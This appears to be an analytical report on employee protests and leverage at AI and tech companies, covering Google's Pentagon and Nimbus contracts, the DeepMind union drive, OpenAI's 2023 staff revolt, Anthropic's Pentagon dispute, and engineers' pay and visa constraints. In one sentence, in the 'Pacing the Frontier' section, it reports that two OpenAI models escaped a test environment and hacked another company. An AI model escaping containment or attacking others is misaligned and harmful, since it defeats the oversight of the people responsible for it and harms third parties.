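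On 1 November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment and the company's handling of it. Belfield credits the walkout with helping to end forced arbitration for full-time staff, which had kept them from taking such complaints to court. The walkout shows that Google's workers could organise a large stoppage quickly. But harassment affected many of them personally, and none of their protests over a military contract has been as large.

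Google became less tolerant of protest. In November 2019 it fired four employees who had been active in workplace campaigns. Google said they had broken data-security rules, but the employees said it was punishing them for organising. The company also resumed competing for military work, and in 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

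Project Nimbus was harder to leave than Maven. Google and Amazon signed the contract, worth about $1.2 billion, in 2021 to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, a Google lawyer warned colleagues before the bid that the company would have to accept terms favourable to the government and would have "almost no ability to sue". The newsletter also cites an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, which found that the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products.

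On 16 April 2024, workers held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days, for a total of about 50 according to the protesters' group. Google said that everyone it fired had taken part in disrupting its buildings, but some of them said they had never joined the protest. Occupying an office is riskier than signing a letter, so the firings do not prove that Google would have punished people for signing a petition, but they gave anyone considering a bolder protest a reason to hesitate.

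On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he said the agreement ruled out any military use of its technology. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles". Some London staff began organising a union in February 2025.

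### One man's campaign

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to keep Google from accepting. His essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed inside account, though it gives his side and does not reveal what the most important person he lobbied told him in private.

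Turner had first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to immigration agencies. Google had already ignored a large petition on the issue, and he expected it to be ready for sit-ins and strikes too. He judged that the company "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting", but might care about ten who were very hard to replace. He then decided that Jeff Dean alone might be enough.

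Dean was Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini, its main AI model. He had publicly criticised the immigration authorities, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Dean had, in effect, already agreed to leave if Google signed.

Turner also worried that a larger group would be easy to break up. If several senior people threatened to resign together, Pichai could offer some of them $15 million each to stay, and the rest would lose confidence. Relying on one person avoids that risk, but if that person does nothing, there is no one else to carry out the threat.

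In late February Turner posted a message on an internal DeepMind channel and noted which colleagues reacted with a heart. He then approached them privately and within a day or two had about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. In March he recruited Dean and several others to sign a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

The brief seems to have had some effect. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven eight years earlier. A former official said the signatures of Google's staff had added to those worries. Turner thinks these worries slowed the negotiations, which is plausible, but the two sides still reached a deal.

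Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and brought a 25-page proposal. Its contract terms would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and bulk profiling of people. A seven-person review body, including two people from Google's cloud business, would advise on government contracts. Managers could overrule the body, but once a year they would have to tell the company's AI employees when they had done so. Turner wanted Dean to lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

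On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Those two referred him to their subordinates, who were interested but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" agreement.

### What Google signed

In the last days before the deal, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. They argued that this was the only way Google could guarantee that the military would not use the company's AI to do serious harm. More than 20 of the signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

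News of the agreement came out on Monday 27 April. Turner heard about it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat, because Google had not announced it to staff. In early May, when the letter had about a thousand signatures, a DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that many colleagues still did not know the agreement existed.

Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* cites The Information's report that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no right to control or veto the government's decisions.

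These limits are weaker than they first appear. The word "domestic" leaves out people abroad. The agreement does not define how much human oversight is "appropriate", and it would allow a weapon that had enough. It also states only that the AI "should not" serve these purposes, which Turner considers non-binding. Google might not learn of a breach, since the military would use the models on classified networks.

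A Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, told The New York Times that the company was proud to be one of several supplying AI for national security. She said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Google also said the agreement only amended an existing contract. Later in the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*, Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles, gives employees dedicated channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation.

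Google's internal review sometimes stops a project. Turner acknowledges that the company dropped out of bidding for a military drone contract this year, apparently on ethical grounds. Reviewers can reject a drone contract because they know what it is for, but an agreement covering every lawful use gives them no particular use to examine.

### People who left

Turner left on 9 June without another job to go to. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, also resigned that month. He called himself a pacifist and complained that there had been no internal debate about the agreement, according to Business Today (2026). When Turner wrote his essay in July, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the agreement.

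Dean announced his departure on 5 August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that he was founding a start-up with three colleagues. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but admitted that nothing public connected his decision with the Pentagon. Dean left more than three months after Google signed the contract. If he had threatened to leave in April, Google would have had to weigh the contract against losing one of Gemini's leaders, and Turner believes the threat would have stopped the deal. Nobody can test that, but Google's willingness to carry on without Dean in August is some evidence against it.

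Andreas Kirsch, another AI researcher, resigned in early October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings, and said current models were "not robust enough" for such work, according to Mint.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. She told The Intercept that she stopped work the day after the April agreement, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). This was a refusal, but it could hardly have inconvenienced the Pentagon, because her project had nothing to do with weapons.

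Liguori had already spent about a year organising colleagues, and in February she had helped arrange a demonstration outside the London office. She came to think that petitions were too weak. HR NEWS quotes her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

### The union

In April, members of the Communication Workers Union among DeepMind's London staff voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition for their union and Unite. The company pointed out that its staff as a whole had not voted. The organisers want Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its promise on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

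Google declined to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not lead to an agreement, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) relays a WIRED report that a successful vote would cover roughly 1,000 people. A union official said management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

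By 1 December the ballot still had no date. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of eligible staff at 1,200 and reports that organisers hope more than half will vote. Google's lawyers argue that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, and could not decide which contracts staff work on. They have a point. Compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more, so a union could win the ballot and still have no legal right to bargain over Pentagon contracts.

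### Why the result was different

Money alone does not explain why Google gave way in 2018 and not in 2026. Greene told staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google's July 2025 AI contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.05 per cent of its parent company Alphabet's annual revenue. Google could easily have done without either contract. Later government business was presumably worth more, but Google had hoped for that in 2018 too.

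Competitors were also ready to replace Google both times. Amazon and Microsoft wanted military work in 2018. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted agreements comparable to Google's. This made it easier for Google's managers to argue that refusing would achieve nothing. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would still have supplied its AI. But the Pentagon could have replaced Google in 2018 too, so the presence of rivals cannot be the main difference between the two cases.

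Bargaining power had become concentrated in a few star researchers, whom Google still struggled to keep. In 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought back Noam Shazeer and a colleague, but Shazeer left again two years later (Fortune, 2026). Lesser-known engineers had less power, because Google had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 and AI was writing more and more code. Dean was the only senior executive who publicly opposed the government's position, and he did so by signing a brief about another company.

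Far fewer employees took part in 2026 than in 2018. The 3,000 who had signed the Maven letter by April 2018 made up about 3.5 per cent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees, while the 600 who signed in 2026 made up about 0.3 per cent of the roughly 190,000 it had at the end of 2025. Part of the gap arose because the Maven protesters had about three months between the first news reports and Google's decision, while the later letter went round in a few days. Opinion inside DeepMind may not have shifted as much. Turner's 250 signatures, some of which came from Google's other research staff, equal about 4 per cent of DeepMind's estimated 6,000 employees.

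Some employees probably didn't sign the letter because they were afraid. Current and former employees told the BBC that speaking publicly about military work could damage their careers, and employees knew about the Nimbus firings. Others disagreed with the protest. Liguori says that many colleagues think the West has to defend itself against Russia and China, and that the laboratory's staff disagree much more about military use in general than about autonomous weapons.

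The clearest difference between 2018 and 2026 is political pressure. Officials criticised Google for leaving Maven, but they did not punish it. In 2026 the company could see what the government was doing to Anthropic, and it was fighting antitrust cases brought by the same government. Refusing was therefore likely to put much more at risk than one contract, and the consequences were harder to predict.

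But pressure from this government can't explain everything. Google signed Nimbus in 2021 and fired the protesters in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and it dropped its promise on weapons a year before the Pentagon's ultimatum. Its managers had already decided they wanted military customers. In 2018 they seem to have been unsure, and a few thousand signatures were enough to decide the matter. By April 2026 a similar petition had to change the minds of managers who had made their choice and also had reason to fear the government. With only one company to study, nobody can say exactly how much that choice and the government's pressure each mattered, but it seems unlikely that another 2,400 signatures would have been enough.

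### Would a strike have worked?

DeepMind's organisers have discussed a "research strike", in which staff would stop improving Gemini but might continue other work. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand one, because their systems need constant maintenance.

She is probably right that it would hurt Google. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already months behind schedule by August, and DeepMind had lost several leading researchers to rivals. If 1,000 people in London stopped work, the laboratory would be without about a sixth of its staff. Their American colleagues could keep the existing service running, but the next model would probably be late. Google might well give up a $200 million contract to avoid that, unless the government threatened it with something worse.

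A strike at Google would affect the Pentagon much less, since it could keep its current version of Gemini or get newer models from OpenAI and xAI. A successful strike would therefore end much as the Maven protest did, with another company doing the work Google gave up. Staff at several companies would have to refuse at the same time to deprive the Pentagon of frontier AI, and as of 2026 they had not managed a strike at any of them.

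## Employee pressure at other AI and technology companies

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, and nearly all the staff threatened to resign. About two days later they had most of what they wanted. No other campaign by AI staff has involved such a large share of a company or won so quickly, but these employees were defending their chief executive.

### OpenAI, November 2023

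OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the three directors who were holding out reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, publicly regretted it and wanted the directors to go.

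Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Two of the three directors left, and the third, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on as a member of a new board. Altman did not join it until the following March.

A threat by hundreds of people to resign is usually hard to believe, because most need a salary and none can be sure that the others will leave too. Microsoft, which had agreed to hire Altman and Brockman, solved both problems by telling the signers that it would offer all of them jobs, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by PYMNTS. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, ran the data centers OpenAI used and had rights to its technology, so the staff could have carried on with much the same work. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce, a business software company, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

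Staying had also become risky. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune considered that sale almost certain to fall through without Altman. Each new signature made the company's collapse more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign. In an ordinary strike, people who keep working still get their wages, but the last employees to stay at OpenAI might have been left with worthless shares.

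Few of the signers wanted to work for Microsoft, which they thought slow and bureaucratic, and they used the letter as a bargaining chip, according to Business Insider reporting summarised in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). The threat was therefore partly a bluff, but the directors could not tell how many people would follow Altman, and losing even half would have been disastrous.

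The signers also accused the board of saying that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who believed that should have been hard to threaten, yet they gave way. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and that Microsoft had signalled it would not object.

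OpenAI's board had the legal power to restrain its chief executive, and the staff helped him defeat the board. Employees might therefore protect the head of an AI company who wanted to misuse its models, at least if they liked him and did not know what he was planning. OpenAI's staff organised over a weekend, but they had little to lose. Employees who wanted to restrain their chief executive would have a harder time, because they would be risking the value of their own shares and probably no company would have promised to hire them all.

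### Letters to Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce

Employees who objected to their companies' government contracts in 2018 and 2019 had much less support. The first wave of objections came in June 2018, when American officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border.

More than 100 Microsoft employees, and eventually several hundred, asked the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The chief executive, Satya Nadella, criticised the separation of migrant families at the border but said the contract covered email, calendars and document management, and Microsoft kept it. At Salesforce, more than 650 employees asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to reconsider selling software to US Customs and Border Protection. He also kept the contract, and the company set up an office to advise on the ethical use of its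 products.

About 450 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling Rekognition, its face-recognition software, to the police and to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE used, according to an anonymous article by one of them in October 2018. The day before the article appeared, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told a conference that America would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Amazon did not suspend police use of Rekognition until June 2020, during the national protests over the police killing of George Floyd. It later extended the suspension indefinitely.

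Microsoft's employees protested again in February 2019, after the US Army had agreed to pay up to $479 million for headsets based on the company's HoloLens, which would display information in front of soldiers' eyes in combat. More than 100 signed a letter complaining that they had not agreed to develop weapons. Nadella answered that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected for their protection. In 2021 the army expanded the programme to as much as $21.9 billion over ten years. But the headsets gave some soldiers headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Anduril, the weapons company that had also worked on Maven, took over the programme.

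In October 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that employees who did not want to work on a military project could ask to move to another one. This is considerate, and DeepMind's union organisers are asking for something similar. But an individual right to refuse helps the employee much more than it helps anyone hoping to stop the work. It also protects the project, because managers learn early who might refuse and can replace them one at a time with people who have no objection.

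### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A later campaign at Microsoft achieved more. From 2024, a group of employees called No Azure for Apartheid demanded that the company stop supplying the Israeli military with Azure, its cloud computing service. The group said more than 1,500 employees had signed its petition, which would be about 0.7 per cent of the staff.

In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 it dismissed two engineers who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. In May it said reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it admitted it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

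On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians on Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered another review. That month protesters set up a camp at its headquarters, where police arrested 18 people. A small group also occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four more employees.

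On 25 September Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspapers' account, and that Microsoft had cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He thanked The Guardian for its reporting. The ministry's other contracts continued, so the protesters got only a small part of what they wanted.

It is hard to know how much the employees contributed. Microsoft resisted them for more than a year, then acted within two months of the report. Its terms of service already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, so once there was evidence of it, the company could act without changing its policy. But the campaign had made the contract controversial, and the journalists relied partly on leaked documents and sources inside Microsoft, so one person with access to the right document may have had more effect than hundreds of people who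 signed petitions.

The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 kept its recordings by moving them off Microsoft's European servers within days of the August story, and that intelligence sources expected the unit to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic itself refused the US government. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The dispute began that September, when the two sides started negotiating over the use of Claude on the department's internal AI platform, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the military must make its own operational decisions. But he argued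 that the two exceptions covered broad areas of use rather than such decisions, and that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

The talks collapsed in late February. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep hostile suppliers from sabotaging military systems. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), the administration had previously applied the label only to foreign companies. Hours after the talks collapsed, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected.

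In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to put aside their differences and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google early on. By 28 February, 93 people from OpenAI, about 2 per cent of its staff, and 573 from Google had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March there were nearly 900 signers in all. More than 30 people from the two companies also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. By then Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, was the only person there publicly known to have resigned over its Pentagon deal. She thought the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy had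 deserved more deliberation.

The letter's organisers understood that the companies needed to refuse together. But the signers had only a few days to recruit colleagues and stop a deal that their managers could make in hours.

They also claimed that the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The 1950 law lets a president require companies to prioritise orders for national defence. If a court upheld such an order, Anthropic's managers might have to obey it, and its engineers would then have to decide whether to refuse on their own.

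Anthropic sued under two laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation after finding that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought them irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

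That reasoning would weaken one safeguard engineers might try to build, which is training a model to refuse certain orders. A government may be able to treat the training itself as grounds for excluding the company, whatever the orders were. The ruling allows other federal agencies to keep using Claude, but it bars military contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the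 full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford the loss, and its staff more than doubled that same year. The refusal kept Claude out of uses the company objected to, but the Pentagon soon had agreements with OpenAI, Google and others. A company can refuse more effectively than its employees can, because it controls the product and has lawyers and money, but, like them, it can be replaced.

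### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint appeal by AI staff, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. The signers warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to set the pace of that research deliberately.

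On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed a request to the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026), and the total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ about 16,000 people, so the first-day signers would equal roughly 7 per cent of their staff. The share would be lower if it included the workforces of Meta and the smaller laboratories whose staff also signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the appeal. Altman said the same day that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei, four other Anthropic founders and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signers. Many managers had signed, so the appeal was hardly a staff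 protest against management.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, praises the way the letter was written and emphasises that the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People could sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger was or when to act. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. The broad wording probably attracted many more signers. It also means that the list doesn't show how many of them would stop work if their employer ignored them.

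John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. This could help a future refusal, because someone at OpenAI who worries about the speed of research now knows that hundreds of people at rival companies have publicly expressed the same worry, and knows many of their names. A strike across several laboratories would need contacts like these, but it would also need much more commitment from the people involved.

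The statement has had little visible effect on policy. Amodei later called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies, but in October CNA still described the Trump administration as favouring growth. In a study that month, METR found no sign that research at Anthropic was slowing.

### Leaving over safety

Some employees who thought their company was being reckless left. Amodei and several colleagues quit OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and founded Anthropic. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned and complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, estimated that August that about half of the 30 or so people working on long-term safety at OpenAI had gone. At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma,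 who led research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril.

None of these resignations is known to have stopped a model. The people who left drew attention and sometimes prompted promises, but they gave up their access and their say in later decisions. Hirschman described this problem, in which the members who care most leave first.

Amodei's departure had a larger effect because a group left together and built another company. Five years later that company could refuse the Pentagon, something they could not have made OpenAI do. But they had also created another competitor, and *Pacing the Frontier* gives competition as the reason no company will slow down by itself.

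### Wins and losses

The table compares these campaigns with the ones at Google. It leaves out Anthropic's refusal because management made that decision. The shares are rough because some counts come from organisers and companies' staff numbers change.

| Campaign | Demand | Share of staff | Method | Result | Did another supplier fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Maven, 2018 | leave the contract | 3.5 to 5% | letter, about a dozen resignations | Google did not renew | yes |
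| Google, air gap, 2018 | not to build it | nine people | refused the task | postponed, built later | yes, inside Google |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | end the project | just over 1% | letter, privacy reviewers' objections | ended | no, China had its own search engines |
| Google walkout, 2018 | change the handling of harassment | 10 to 20% | one-day stoppage | some demands met | does not apply |
| Microsoft, ICE, 2018 | cancel the contract | under 0.5% | letter | contract kept | no gap |
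| Salesforce, border agency, 2018 | reconsider the contract | about 2% | letter | contract kept, ethics office created | no gap |
| Amazon, Rekognition, 2018 | stop sales to police | under 0.1% | letter | refused, then suspended in 2020 | yes |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | cancel the contract | about 0.1% | letter | contract kept and expanded | no gap |
| OpenAI, 2023 | restore Altman | 97% | threat to resign | restored | does not apply |
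| Google, Nimbus, 2024 | leave the contract | under 0.1% | sit-ins | contract kept, about 50 fired | no gap |
| Microsoft, Israel, 2024–25 | end all military work | about 0.7% | petition, sit-ins, disruption | some services cut to one unit, at least eight fired | reportedly yes |
| Google and OpenAI, Pentagon, 2026 | refuse the Pentagon's terms | 0.3% and 2% | letters, court brief, a few resignations | both companies signed | no gap |
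| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | prepare ways to slow AI research | up to 7% of three laboratories | public statement | two companies agreed, little visible policy effect | does not apply |

Large numbers help, but they don't explain all of the results. Dragonfly's opponents won with a smaller share of staff than the Salesforce protesters, who lost. Dragonfly's opponents included privacy reviewers who could delay the project, and members of Congress were also attacking it. In most of the other successes, people outside the workforce were also pressing the company. Microsoft's investigation followed newspaper reports, Amazon acted during a national protest movement, and OpenAI's staff had the support of investors and a rich prospective employer.

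Managers also gave in more easily when they had little to lose or, as at Google in 2018, were still undecided. Microsoft, for example, could cut off one unit of the Israeli defense ministry and keep the rest of the ministry as a customer. Employees lost when managers had already decided they wanted government work.

Except at OpenAI, the protesters hardly ever withheld enough work to threaten the company's business. Managers can see from a petition that employees are unhappy, then estimate how many will leave. After 2018 they had several years of evidence that very few usually did. These defeats are weak evidence about what a long strike would do, because nobody has tried one.

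The results look worse if the goal is to restrain governments, because no campaign in the table deprived a government for long of something it badly wanted.

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often employee pressure succeeds. Journalists hear about a dispute when someone leaks a letter or gets arrested. They are less likely to hear about a manager who quietly drops a bid because the team is reluctant. This may have happened more often than anyone knows, and leaving it out makes employees look weaker than they are. Journalists also miss petitions that attract a dozen signatures and disappear, which makes employees look stronger than they are.

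The most systematic record is an online archive kept by Collective Action in Tech, a volunteer project that has catalogued hundreds of protests, strikes and union drives in the industry. It covers far more than the famous cases, but it depends largely on public reports, so it can't show what employees achieved or failed to achieve in private. Researchers have done little to fill this gap. Reis notes that studies of collective action around algorithms have concentrated on gig workers, artists and contractors, probably because well-paid AI researchers who can easily change jobs seemed to have little reason to resist.

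## Pay, visas, contracts and weak unions among AI engineers

AI researchers who are fired for refusing an order can usually find another well-paid job. But they may lose shares worth millions of dollars, and some may have to leave the country.

### Shares and vesting

AI companies pay their engineers partly in shares, which vest (become the engineers' property) gradually, usually over four years. Engineers who resign or are dismissed lose whatever has not vested. Many companies also have a "cliff", which usually means that the first quarter of the shares vests only after a full year (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

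OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). An engineer promised $6 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would receive stock at that rate.

| Engineer leaves after | Keeps | Loses | Loses if the share price has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months, with a one-year cliff | nothing | $6 million | $12 million |
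| 11 months, with no cliff | $1.4 million | $4.6 million | $9.3 million |
| one year | $1.5 million | $4.5 million | $9 million |
| three years | $4.5 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |

Companies often promise more shares to people they want to keep, so leaving may not get cheaper with time. If this engineer got another $6 million of shares at the end of the second year, leaving a year later would cost $6 million instead of $1.5 million. The Verge reported that in August 2025 OpenAI promised about 1,000 research and engineering staff special bonuses spread over two years.

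Technology companies use vesting cliffs, the initial period before any of an employee's shares vest, to limit staff turnover, as TechSpot notes. But OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and xAI made a similar change, according to Fortune (2025). The companies wanted to attract recruits who worried about losing their jobs before any shares vested. The changes also reduced how much a new employee would lose financially if fired for refusing an order.

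### Rich enough to leave

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, so OpenAI and Anthropic have let staff sell some to investors. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion worth. A stock-market listing gives many more people a chance to sell. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing but that "it may be a while", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

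Anthropic's employees cannot sell all their shares at once. Mint reports that they could sell 10 per cent on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's first quarterly results, early in 2027. After that, most will have to fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, many at least 60 days ahead.

An employee who had $10 million in vested shares and sold as many as possible on the first day would still have $9 million in the company. The employee could resign without forfeiting those shares, but would lose $1.8 million if a strike or a fight with the government cut the share price by 20 per cent, even if no one had made a threat. Selling just before a strike would be difficult under these rules and might count as insider trading.

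Money also makes it easier to refuse. Sherwood News asked in 2024 why OpenAI's employees would stay if they were already rich and could get a job or funding anywhere, and the company had changed its mission. A researcher who has already sold $5 million of shares can live for years without a salary. Giving up another $4.5 million would be a real sacrifice, but the researcher would not lose their home. Most data-center technicians don't have savings like that.

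A rival company may also make up what an engineer loses by quitting. In 2025 Meta offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million to leave their employers. But such offers don't help engineers who stay and strike, because a rival pays people to work for it. If the rival has a similar government contract, an engineer who moves there may end up helping the same ministry.

Some engineers also have to wait before they can join a rival. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had agreements barring some British staff from working for a competitor for up to a year, while still receiving full pay. California does not enforce such agreements, which is one reason its engineers change jobs so easily.

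### Visas

Some foreign engineers in the United States lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those at American institutions, 37 per cent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 per cent in China.

Where people studied is only a rough guide to where they were born. Many immigrants also have citizenship or a green card, so they can stay in the country whether or not they keep their jobs. AI companies do not publish how many of their staff have temporary visas, but the share must be well below the 63 per cent who studied abroad.

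Many of those who do have temporary visas are on the H-1B, which an employer sponsors. If the job ends, they can stay for up to 60 days, or until their authorised stay runs out if that is sooner. During this time another employer can file a petition for them, and they can generally start the new job once the government receives it, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. A famous researcher might find a new job in a few days, but hundreds of strikers looking at the same time would probably need longer.

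On 11 September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period. Workers, and the spouses and children who depend on their visas, would generally have to leave the country as soon as the job ended. The rule would also cover the O-1, a visa for people with extraordinary ability. National Law Review's *DHS Seeks to Roll Back Grace Period for H-1B, Other Employment-Based Nonimmigrants* explains that the public could comment until 10 November and that the grace period remains in force until the department issues a final rule.

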